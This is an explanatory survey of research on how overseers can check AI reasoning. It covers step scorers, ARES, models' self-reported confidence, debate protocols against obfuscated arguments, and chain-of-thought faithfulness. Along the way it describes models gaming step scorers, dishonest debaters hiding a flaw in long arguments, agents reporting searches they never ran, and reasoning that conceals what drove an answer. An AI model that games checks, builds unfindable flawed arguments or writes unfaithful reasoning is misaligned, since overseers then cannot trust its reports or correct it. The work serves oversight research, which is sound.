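A process reward model, or step scorer, is trained to score each step of a solution, usually between 0 and 1. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The researchers trained a step scorer using only the labels up to the first mistake in each solution. They then had a model write 1,860 solutions to each test problem and picked the one that the step scorer rated highest. The chosen solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a scorer trained only on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two scorers had learned from different data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that removed this difference.

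Human labels are expensive, so later papers, including *Math-Shepherd* (2023), generated labels automatically. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which a model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how many completions reach the known answer.

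Such a label measures the chance of eventual success, not whether the step is right. A model can recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one. Zhang and colleagues trained one scorer on 860,000 automatically labelled examples and another on about 264,000 human-labelled ones. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, the scorer trained on automatic labels got 40.1 out of 100 and the one trained on human labels got 56.5. But the scorer trained on automatic labels was slightly better at picking solutions with the right answer (65.9% against 64.9%).

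A scorer that judges final answers well may still be poor at finding mistakes in the steps, because many solutions reach the right answer through a flawed step. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested scorers on such solutions. Their own two scorers found the mistake in 54% and 58% of cases on average, and every other open scorer they tested found it in fewer than half. Four of those other scorers gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that these four had mostly learned to judge answers.

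A high score is also weaker evidence of good reasoning if developers trained the model to get high scores. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly against a step scorer can exploit the scorer's flaws without reasoning any better.

### Product, minimum or last step

Comparing whole solutions requires combining the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, as do Zhang and colleagues. Lightman and colleagues describe the product as the probability that every step is correct. Because their training labels stop at the first mistake, each score estimates the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were, which is what the product rule requires.

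Others use the lowest score, including *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) and, in its main experiments, *SCAN* (2025). A third group uses only the last step's score. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) and *SPARE* (2025) report that this worked best for their scorers, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found it marginally better than the product. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also uses the last step's score.

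Most of this disagreement probably comes from the labels. Suppose a scorer trained on completions gives a three-step solution 0.3, 0.6 and 0.95, with the scores rising as the solution gets past an early difficulty. The last score already takes the earlier steps into account, whereas the minimum (0.3) and the product (0.17) penalise the solution for a difficulty it has overcome. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for scorers trained on completions, while the product and the minimum worked better for those trained on the judgements of people or of another model. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had reported much the same about the last score.

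Anyone given a single score for a chain should therefore ask how it was calculated, and secondhand accounts are not always reliable. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* says that Lightman and colleagues used the minimum step score, although their main text gives the product of the step scores. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for the SCAN model, although SCAN's developers mainly used the minimum.

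The choice of how to combine step scores resembles the legal dispute over proof of several elements. Multiplying the scores follows the product rule, taking the lowest is the MIN rule, and using only the last score is like applying the standard of proof only to the conclusion. Although averaging did slightly better in its tests, *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* uses the minimum on the grounds that a single error invalidates a proof. That is a good reason to reject averaging, but not to prefer the minimum to the product. One certain error brings both to zero, and only the product falls as doubtful steps accumulate.

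The product also has a weakness, because leaving out a step can raise a solution's score. The comparison below applies four rules to the damaged-records argument, with and without step 4, the claim that nothing else wrote to the table. One of the rules is the geometric mean, which for five steps is the fifth root of the product and so removes the penalty for length.

| Rule | All five steps | Without step 4 |
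|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Geometric mean | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The table assumes that the other scores stay the same. A good scorer would notice the gap and mark step 5 down.

In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) deleted one step from a solution, rescored the edited version, and put it into a pool of 32 candidates. In each of the 14 combinations of seven scorers and two sets of mathematics problems, the deletion changed the chosen solution more often when step scores were combined by their product than by their geometric mean. The average difference was 9.6 percentage points, and 11 of the 14 differences were statistically significant. On average, the product was also less stable than the minimum score or the last step's score.

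With the Qwen scorer, whose documented rule is the product, the effect was small and might be due to chance. The choice of rule also made little difference to accuracy with this scorer. On 500 easier problems, the product and the geometric mean each picked 447 right answers. On 500 harder ones, the product picked 372 and the geometric mean picked 369. The two rules often chose different solutions, but usually both were correct.

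These experiments concern choosing among solutions, where only the order of the scores matters. An overseer judging a single argument needs a probability, so the choice of rule matters much more. The geometric mean may rank solutions as well as the product does, but a geometric mean of 0.89 does not mean there is an 89% chance that all five steps are right.

### How ARES handles inherited errors

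Even a good step scorer can miss an inherited error if it reads the faulty claim and the step that relies on it together. You and colleagues designed a method called ARES to prevent this. It divides a chain into premises, which come with the problem, and derived claims, which the model added, and then proceeds as follows:

1. The program keeps or drops each premise at random, with a probability that the user sets in advance.
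2. A language model estimates, from 0 to 1, how strongly the premises that remain support the first derived claim.
3. The program keeps that claim with the same probability. A claim with support of 0.8 survives in about 80% of runs.
4. The model judges the next claim using only what the program has kept, and so on to the end of the chain.
5. The program repeats the whole run many times. Each claim's score is the average support it received.

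One test problem shows why this helps. Its premises are rules for deriving one symbol from another. A chain correctly reached the symbol AZ, then used a nonexistent rule to get SG from AZ, and then used a real rule to get C6 from SG. A checker that could see every earlier claim gave the last step the maximum score because SG was among those claims. ARES gave SG a score of zero and discarded it, so C6 had no support either.

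On the damaged-records argument, ARES would keep all of the first four claims in about 62% of runs and give step 5 a score of 0.9 in those runs. If the model scored step 5 at 0 whenever any of the four was missing, the average would be 0.55, the same as the product. If the agent had also recorded a fact that the conclusion didn't need, dropping that fact wouldn't change the score. In principle, ARES compounds the doubt about the steps a conclusion needs and ignores irrelevant ones, without anyone having to sort them first.

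You and colleagues also worked out how many runs are enough. For a chain with *m* derived claims, the number of runs *N* must satisfy:

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

Here *ε* is the largest acceptable error in any score, and *δ* is the acceptable chance that some score is further off than that. Getting ten scores to within 0.1 with 90% confidence takes 265 runs. A thousand scores would take 496, because the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of scores. It grows faster with precision, since halving *ε* requires four times as many runs. In practice, the program can reuse earlier judgements whenever the same claims survive, and it needed 3% to 31% of the model calls that the formula implies.

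This guarantee covers only sampling error. It means that the scores are close to the average the language model would give over endless runs, but the model's judgements may still be wrong. If the model wrongly judges that an empty search rules out a hand-run script, more runs will not correct the mistake.

ARES did best on long artificial chains made of rules like those above. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, its F1 was 90.3%, 27.6 points above the next method. F1 combines the share of faulty steps a method finds with the share of flagged steps that are actually faulty; here it is averaged over faulty and sound steps. On chains of up to 50 steps, ARES stayed at 89% or higher, while the other methods fell to between 30% and 40%.

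The researchers built those chains to contain inherited errors, and the advantage was smaller elsewhere:

| Test | Judge | ARES | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench (mathematics) | GPT-4o-mini | 64.0% | 64.3% |
| PRMBench (mathematics) | Qwen3-4B | 63.6% | 67.5% |
| DeltaBench (long reasoning) | GPT-4o-mini | 70.8% | 69.9% |
| DeltaBench (long reasoning) | Qwen3-4B | 49.8% | 57.9% |
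| Recipes with missing steps | GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 58.9% |
| Recipes with missing steps | Qwen3-4B | 51.7% | 60.1% |

On PRMBench, simply asking the judge to mark every step of the chain at once worked best with both judges. With Qwen3-4B, a small model that tended to accept whatever claim came next, ARES led only on the artificial chains. You et al. acknowledge that ARES can improve on a judge only if the judge can already tell whether one claim supports another. Both judges are now old and weak, so a current model might do considerably better.

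Another test compared how often ARES and other methods chose a correct solution over an altered one. Using only the final step's score, ARES chose correctly 66% of the time and the next best method 31%. Random guessing would get 50%, so the other methods probably gave many pairs equal scores, which counted as failures. When each method averaged its scores over all the steps, a simpler method beat ARES by 79% to 73%. This pattern fits the way ARES works, because its final score already includes the doubt about all earlier steps.

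ARES also treats the premises as true or uses the probabilities the user assigns them, so it could catch an agent that misquotes the log but not wrong times in the log itself. Some arguments also contain flaws that no check of individual steps can find.

### Whether models can state their own doubt

Having the agent say how sure it is after each step would take fewer resources. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tested this on mathematics problems with four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. After each step, the model gave one percentage for its confidence in that step and another for its confidence that the whole solution was still on track. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first mistake in each solution. On 100 faulty solutions that people had already marked, it had found the exact step 85 times.

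The models' confidence rarely fell much when they made a mistake. At the first wrong step, their average confidence in the whole solution was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by ten points or more in 8.7% of cases for Llama and in at most 1.6% for the other three models.

The models also failed to combine their doubts about individual steps. Confidence in the whole solution should never exceed confidence in its weakest step, and should usually be lower. But at the first mistake, the models' confidence in the step and in the whole solution differed by less than half a point on average. For one Qwen model, confidence in the whole was about nine points higher than the product of its confidence in each step. An overseer who read "95% on track" at the end of such a chain would learn little more than the model's opinion of its latest step.

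Theron used AUROC to measure how well models' stated confidence separates good steps from bad ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad step has lower confidence than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Theron counted every step from the first mistake onwards as bad. The models' confidence in the whole solution scored between 0.50 and 0.60, while simply counting the steps so far scored between 0.69 and 0.74. This labelling slightly favours the step count, because it puts most of the bad steps late in a solution. But confidence did no better when Theron compared only steps at the same position (0.50 to 0.56), or used it to separate solutions with right answers from those with wrong ones (0.51 to 0.55).

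The models did respond to doubt that came from outside. When Theron replaced the confidence figures at the first mistake with 10%, the models reached the right answer 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than when the figures were 95%. The same change at a sound step made them abandon good reasoning and lowered accuracy by up to 22.8 points.

An outside checker is therefore useful only if enough of its alarms are real. If a warning gains *g* points on a real mistake and loses *c* points on a sound step, the share of alarms that are real must exceed:

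c / (g + c)

For Llama, with a gain of 10.2 points and a loss of 13.0, more than 56% of the checker's alarms must be correct. This threshold ranged from about 21% to 81%, depending on the model and whether it was instructed to reconsider when confidence was low.

The four models are small and old, and none was trained to reason at length before answering, so larger models may judge themselves better. Still, an overseer should want evidence of that before relying on an agent's own percentages.

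A model's internal activity may reveal more than its stated confidence. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, slightly altered the numbers that represent each word inside the model and looked for words whose probability changed a lot. In faulty solutions, the 10% of words that this method ranked as most doubtful included the first mistake 34% to 45% of the time. Choosing the words the model had given the lowest probability found it 15% to 27% of the time. The new method still misses the first mistake more than half the time, and it requires access to the model's internals.

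Another option is to compare several answers to the same question. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested 21 measures of uncertainty and found that two based on agreement between answers did best overall. Those measures cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

### Passing doubt from one agent to another

An agent that relies on another agent's message can be confident and wrong for the same reason that x = 5 looked right. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, give a formula for the risk that this adds. Let *u* be the chance that an agent makes a mistake of its own. For each message it receives, let *r* be the chance that the message is wrong and *α* the chance that the agent accepts a wrong message instead of challenging it. Then:

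chance of error = 1 − (1 − u) × (1 − α₁r₁) × (1 − α₂r₂) × …

Suppose one agent reads a server log and is wrong 10% of the time. A second agent uses its report, accepts 80% of wrong reports, and makes its own mistakes 5% of the time. The second agent's chance of error is 1 − 0.95 × 0.92, or about 13%. If it accepted only 20% of wrong reports, its chance of error would be about 7%, below the first agent's 10%. The chance of error can therefore fall along a chain if later agents check what they receive.

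The formula assumes that incoming errors are independent. If two agents read the log and both report to a third, the formula puts the risk of error at about 20%. But if both would be wrong for the same reason, such as a faulty clock, the formula counts one fault twice, and the true risk is about 14%. It also does not account for how weakly two such matching reports confirm each other.

Liu and colleagues' formula also relies on each agent's own report of how far it accepts a message, and Theron's results give reason to be wary of such reports. The formula still usually improved existing measures of doubt. In tests with teams of four small models on mathematics, medical questions and programming, it raised the measures' AUROC by an average of 6.1% of the original value. The AUROC rose from 0.754 to 0.842 for one Qwen model on medical questions, but it fell in a few settings, in one case from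 0.535 to 0.498.

*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) divides the uncertainty of each decision a single agent makes into two parts. The first is how much the decision would vary if every earlier decision stayed fixed. The second is how much it varies because the earlier ones could have gone differently. In the damaged-records case, an agent might always blame the update after searching one hour of the log and always blame a script after searching another. All the uncertainty in its final decision would then come from the choice of hour.

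Calculating the second part exactly would require exploring every path the agent could have taken. UProp instead samples several possible decisions at each step, follows one of them, and uses the spread of the others to estimate how much uncertainty passes to the next step. This improved AUROC by 2.3% to 11% over methods designed for single answers. However, UProp measures variation, so an agent that chose the wrong hour every time would appear to have no uncertainty.

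### When software can check every step

All of these methods estimate whether a step is right. For some kinds of reasoning, ordinary software can settle it. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every line is an assumption or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) gives a small example, a proof that if A is true, then B implies A:

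1. Assume A.
2. Assume B.
3. A is true, by line 1.
4. So B implies A, by lines 2 and 3.

Applying the same rule once more completes the proof. The checker doesn't need the meanings of A and B. It confirms that line 3 repeats line 1 accurately and that line 4 fits the rule, so no line in a proof it accepts can misstate an earlier line, fail to follow, or inherit either kind of mistake.

If a working checker accepts the argument, every step is valid, whether there are four or ten million. This holds however the agent found the proof and however confident it was.

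The same approach works for parts of a computer program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training a model with "contracts", checks derived from the kinds of input and output that each building block of a program declares. Unlike a step scorer, which predicts whether a step is correct, a contract tests the step, and for some properties it tests every possible case. But a contract checks only the properties it specifies, so it could reject a program that supplies a date where a customer number belongs and still accept one that supplies the wrong customer's number.

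The remaining doubt is whether someone proved the right statement. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts its customer list, and an agent proves that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement. The proof is valid, but nobody required the output to contain the same customers as the input. The drafted rules in Khosravi and Huo's clinical-trials experiment had a fault of this kind because they left out the certificates that can extend a deadline.

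People still have to read the statement and the assumptions, and trust the checker. This is far less work than reading the proof, because a statement may take one page when its proof takes thousands. But a statement about a large program can itself be long and technical.

In the damaged-records case, a proof could settle part of step 3. An agent might prove that no path through the update's code can write to the customer table, given an accurate description of how the database behaves. That would rule out the update as the cause of the damage, however long the proof was. But the proof cannot show that the server's clock was right on the day, that the disk was sound, or that the agent examined the version of the code the company released.

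## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Checking an argument step by step works only if someone can find the faulty step. An obfuscated argument is one that people know or suspect is flawed, but nobody can find the flaw with reasonable effort. Whoever made the argument can't find it either, so obfuscated arguments can arise without any intent to deceive. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a change to a program that puts all the logic for some task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't pinpoint them, and whoever wrote it probably can't either.

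In an obfuscated argument, every step looks strong, and no step is a better place to look for the flaw than any other. An argument can be long without being obfuscated. For example, a proof checker would find any invalid line in a proof of ten million lines. An argument can also be weak without being obfuscated. The damaged-records argument is weakest at step 4, and an overseer who knows this can check that step first.

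### One false claim in a hundred

Suppose 100 other programs had access to the damaged customer table. An agent rules them out one by one, claiming that program 1 did not write to the table, that program 2 did not, and so on, and concludes that the update caused the damage. But a counter in the database shows that exactly one of the 100 did write to the table, without recording which. If each program is equally likely to be the one, each of the agent's claims has a probability of 0.99.

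The probability that all 100 claims are true is zero, because the counter shows that one of them is false. If the claims were independent, it would be 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 0.37. The product rule also gives zero when it uses conditional probabilities. Claim 1 has a probability of 99/100, claim 2 has a probability of 98/99 if claim 1 is true, and so on down to claim 100, which is certainly false if the other 99 are true.

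The same 0.99 for each claim is compatible with very different figures for the whole:

| How the errors are related | Probability that all 100 claims are true |
|---|---|
| Exactly one claim is false | 0 |
| The claims are independent | 0.37 |
| The claims are either all true or all false | 0.99 |

The probabilities of the individual steps therefore do not determine the probability of the whole chain. Even a perfectly accurate step scorer would give every claim 0.99, and a reader could not tell from those scores that the argument fails.

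Spot checks are not much better. Suppose the overseer doesn't have the counter and thinks the argument is equally likely to contain no errors or one false claim. Checking 10 claims at random and finding them all true raises the probability of no errors from 0.5 to only about 0.53. Checking 50 raises it to 0.67.

### How the problem arose in debates between people

Researchers discovered how serious this problem is while testing AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer before a human judge. One breaks its case into smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a debate about a large piece of code. The dispute narrows to one function,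 then to one call to a software library, and finally to which version of the library the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

Having the debaters write out the whole argument for a person to check may not be a practical alternative. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a person can follow may be far too long to produce, even when an AI system's own reasoning is short.

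The 2018 theory assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the flaw in a dishonest argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that when people debated physics questions before judges who knew little physics, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as the researchers could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

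The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that this claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each of these two points in the same way.

A version in formal logic shows why this works. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a claim A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts "A" and "if A, then F". The second assertion is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false, and the debater doesn't know which. Splitting both assertions in the same way gives four, of which exactly one is false. Seven rounds give 128 claims, only one of them false, much like the 100 programs.

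The honest debater may have another reason to know that the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that each step has a small chance of containing a flaw. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is probably free of flaws and the other says probably contains one. Checking individual steps rarely helps, because almost all the steps in the dishonest argument are right, as are all the steps in the honest one.

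Barnes and Christiano considered whether judges could distrust long arguments in which every step matters, but honest arguments often had this form too. Two honest arguments had reached about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to decide correctly between the debaters on the smallest claims, and the researchers thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

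Barnes said in reply to a reader that the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. If experts could, the arguments would be hard for the debaters but not truly obfuscated. Still, the logical version shows that someone can hide a flaw without knowing where it is.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. The debater who gives and defends an answer is called the prover, and the opponent is called the estimator. The debate proceeds as follows:

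1. The prover gives an answer and splits the argument for it into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. These figures also determine the probability of each subclaim by itself.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge the remaining claim directly.

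Each round is scored by comparing the estimator's earlier figure for a claim with what its new figures for the subclaims imply. The prover gains points if the earlier figure was wrong in the direction the prover predicted and loses points if it was wrong in the other direction. The estimator gains whatever the prover loses. In the last round, the person's judgement replaces the new figures.

The 100 programs show how this helps an honest estimator. The estimator can assign a probability of 0.99 to each claim and zero to all 100 being true together. Suppose the prover picks program 40, challenges 0.99 as too low, and a person then checks. The prover gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so its average gain is zero. It could do better only by identifying the false claim and challenging that estimate as too high, which would expose the flaw in its own argument.

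The researchers corrected an error in the protocol in July 2026. In the version that Brown-Cohen and Irving described in June 2025, the estimator could give each subclaim's probability on the assumption that the earlier subclaims were true. In the example, the probability that program 100 did not write to the table is zero if the other 99 did not, but 0.99 if nothing is assumed about them. A prover could pick program 100, say that zero is too low, and usually be right, even though the estimator had answered honestly. The corrected version carries forward the subclaim's probability without assuming that the earlier subclaims are true.

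### What the theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. The first, completeness, is that an honest prover can secure a certain minimum average score whatever the estimator does. This holds if the prover can correctly answer every subclaim in its argument and the argument is stable in a sense explained below.

The other result is soundness, which here is a property of the debate's rules, not of an argument, and limits what a dishonest prover can gain. For any strategy the prover uses, some estimator can hold the prover's average score to roughly the minimum that an honest prover can secure, multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that is right on 60% of questions would get at most about 60% of that minimum. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable and neither side can find the flaws.

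These results concern averages over many questions, so the score on one question doesn't show whether that answer is right. The proof shows that a good estimator exists by constructing one using the correct answers, which nobody has in practice. Training would have to produce a similar estimator without them. The limit on the estimator's computation rises more than eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so the prover would have to split 100 claims over several rounds.

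These theorems also require the two debaters to have similar abilities. Irving, answering a reader's question, said that a stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator could not counter. The theorems therefore would not apply if an overseer used a weaker model to check a stronger one.

### How sensitive an argument may be

An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims can cause only small errors in the probability of its conclusion. If no subclaim's probability is wrong by more than *ε*, then:

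error in the conclusion's probability ≤ ρ × ε

*ρ* (rho) measures the argument's sensitivity. If a conclusion depends on 100 claims all being true, *ρ* is 100. An error of 0.01 in each claim's probability can then change the conclusion's probability from 1 to 0, as in the example of the programs.

Other arguments are much less sensitive. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Suppose someone says that 66 of 99 papers do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong, so a judge who checks one at random has at least about a 26% chance of finding a wrong one. If only 50 of the 99 papers supported the claim, a single wrong paper could overturn it.

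| What the conclusion rests on | Sensitivity (*ρ*) | Lowest chance that one random check finds an error if the conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|
| All of 100 claims | 100 | 1% |
| 50 of 99 papers | 50 | 2% |
| 66 of 99 papers | About 4 | About 26% |

Li and colleagues built a simpler debate on this idea. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If her opponent, Bob, shows that the argument is more sensitive than the rules allow, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that reflect how much the conclusion depends on each one, and Alice has to defend it in the next round. Bob has to understand the argument's structure but doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

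If Alice's original answer is wrong, each debate of *d* rounds exposes it with probability at least (1/*ρ*)^*d*, where *ρ* is the sensitivity. With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of exposing it. Checking everything could mean examining 99³ claims, or nearly a million. Unlike the earlier result, this guarantee applies to each question and not just to the average. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that uses human judgement only by asking people questions can do much better.

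### Whether to reject sensitive arguments

These rules can reject a true conclusion. Suppose none of the 100 programs had written to the table. An honest agent that argued by elimination would need all 100 claims to be true, so its argument would be as sensitive as the false one. Barnes raised this objection in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Barnes reads the stability condition as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that depend on every step. Barnes therefore does not think the protocol solves the original examples, where the difficulty was telling honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones.

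Rejecting such arguments still seems right when their claims rest on human judgement. An overseer who cannot tell a 99% probable claim from a certain one has no good basis for accepting 100 such claims together.

The rule should not apply to steps that software can check exactly, such as the lines of a formal proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future systems might require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest. Short arguments like the damaged-records one don't need the rule either, because an overseer can check all five steps even if the conclusion depends heavily on each.

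For longer arguments, the permitted sensitivity should depend on how much checking the overseer can do. An agent cannot avoid the limit by splitting 128 necessary claims into pairs over seven rounds. Each round would have a sensitivity of only 2, but seven rounds would reduce the chance of exposing a false answer to 1 in 128 per debate. Checking all 128 claims would then take less work.

The main drawback is that some conclusions have no sturdier argument to support them. Security reviews often have this form, because a system is secure only if none of its many parts has a serious weakness. Barnes also mentions Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without seeing translated examples. The model might translate well using patterns it has absorbed but be unable to give a person a short, stable argument that a particular translation is right.

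Often, though, the agent can look for a different argument. In the case of the 100 programs, the counter could replace all 100 claims if it showed that only the update had written to the table. With the test on an intact copy, the agent also wouldn't have to rule out each program. Barnes thought the honest debaters in the physics experiments might likewise have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

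Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that enough independent evidence can make a delicate argument stable. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 independent claims, and one line of evidence settles each claim correctly 95% of the time. The chance that all 100 are settled correctly is about 0.6%. With five independent lines of evidence for each claim and a majority vote among them, that chance rises to about 89%. But the debate doesn't check that the evidence is independent. If the lines share a source of error, the vote may add little, and a false argument could pass as a stable one.

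### Subclaims that are hard to put back together

Both forms of debate need a rule for combining the subclaims that gives the right answer whenever the subclaims are judged correctly. Accepting a claim because most papers support it can give the wrong answer even if each paper's support is judged correctly, because the supporting papers may share a false assumption.

Bowkis and colleagues, who doubt that debate can handle correlated research findings, also point out that when the question is whether an AI system is safe, the answer to each subquestion is itself a probability, such as how likely the system is to answer honestly given one experiment. The estimator's table of combinations can represent how the subclaims in one round relate to each other, but it doesn't supply the rule for getting from those subclaims to a probability that the system is safe. (Irving is an author of both their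 paper and the one on prover-estimator debate.)

Some subquestions would also remain hard for people to judge. For example, experts may disagree about how much an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model reveals about a different system. Splitting the problem can still help if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true.

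### Experiments with debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to hold prover-estimator debates about long reading passages, with stronger models judging the final claims. The training had little effect. For the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims strayed from the original question and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5.

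Guan and Hou argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, because the rewards gave the models too weak a signal to learn from. Their experiment can't establish this because all the models were small, the debates were shallow and the judging was noisy. They acknowledge that the result does not refute the theory. They did not test whether the protocol resists hidden flaws.

Other research suggests that the choice of judge matters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models as judges, all on scientific and technological discoveries. People who were less confident at the start benefited more from the debates. Judgements that people or models held with high confidence afterwards were more reliable. If weaker models do not correct their judgements as people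 do, an overseer who uses one as the judge could lose much of the benefit of debate.

Irving wrote in 2025 that most debate experiments since 2020 have been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes recommends using well-trained judges who study each case closely, and testing whether they reach the right answer nearly every time. Many experiments test only whether debate improves on a baseline, which it could do even if the judges still accepted many obfuscated arguments.

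## Whether the written reasoning produced the conclusion

A step scorer or a debate judge examines the argument an AI system gives, but neither can establish that this argument led the system to its conclusion. An agent might blame the update because someone wrote "probably the update" in a support ticket, and then write five steps about log times. Written reasoning is faithful if it reports what actually led the model to its answer.

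An overseer who can't check every step takes some of them on the agent's word, much as a court relies on a witness.

### The chain of thought as testimony

Evidence scholars have long studied when to believe a witness. Schum (2005), in *Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence*, reduces the matter to three questions, which he derived from the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief. He had searched more than fifty legal treatises for the questions lawyers ask when they attack or defend a witness's credibility, and all 24 that he found fitted under these three. Each has a rough equivalent for an agent:

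| Schum's question about a witness | Equivalent for an agent | How the agent could fail in the damaged-records case |
|---|---|---|
| Do they believe what they say? | Does the text match the information the model goes on to use? | It writes that the clock is right but adds an hour to every time in its searches |
| Did they form the belief from the evidence, or from what they expected or wanted? | Does the claim come from what the tools returned? | It expects no other writes and reports an empty search that it never ran |
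| Could they observe accurately? | Did the tools return accurate and complete information? | The search timed out before it reached the right hour |

Claims about things that an agent never observed, as in the second row, were common in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. A model may be biased by training that rewards answers that please people or by a prompt that suggests an answer, rather than by hopes or grudges as a witness might be.

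Schum separates these questions from competence, which is whether the witness had access to the event and could understand it. He had seen intelligence reports in which a source was trusted because the source "had good access", and he considered this a serious mistake. An overseer would make the same mistake by trusting an agent's account of a log just because the trajectory shows that the agent opened it.

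In a second-hand report, all three questions apply to every source in the chain. *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* (2016), which applies Schum's scheme to ancient historians, adds that the first source may never have said anything. If a lead agent writes that a worker agent tested the disk, the overseer has to consider that the worker may never have reported such a test.

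A model differs from a witness in at least two ways. A witness usually has a belief before giving evidence, but it is unclear whether a model has a settled view apart from what it writes and does. Testimony also describes a past event, while a chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it, as working on scratch paper does.

Another difference is responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, someone who asserts a thing invites the hearer to believe it and takes responsibility for its truth. Kant's contrasting example is a person who packs a suitcase in front of someone else, which gives evidence of a journey without promising anything. An agent's final report resembles an assertion, although the agent cannot answer for it as a person can. Its chain of thought is more like the packing. It is useful partly because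 it wasn't written to persuade anyone, so it becomes less useful if the model writes it with a reader in mind.

### Faithful reasoning and correct reasoning

Reasoning can be faithful without being correct, and correct without being faithful. Here "correct" means that the steps are sound and support the conclusion. In the damaged-records case, all four combinations are possible:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
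|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The agent compares the log with a backup, concludes from this that the update ran first, and writes that down | The agent concludes that the update wrote to the table because its code could, and writes exactly that |
| **Unfaithful** | The remark in the ticket settles the agent's answer, and it then writes a good argument from the logs | The remark settles the agent's answer, and it then writes that a search ruled out every other program, although the search timed out |

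Faithful but incorrect reasoning is the easiest for an overseer to deal with, because the mistake is visible in the text. Unfaithful but correct reasoning is the hardest to notice, and people disagree about whether it matters.

### How often models leave out what influenced them

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding an influence they can recognise later. In a careful version described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets the question again with a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is an option it did not choose the first time. If the model switches to B, the line probably influenced it, and the researchers can check whether its reasoning reflects that influence.

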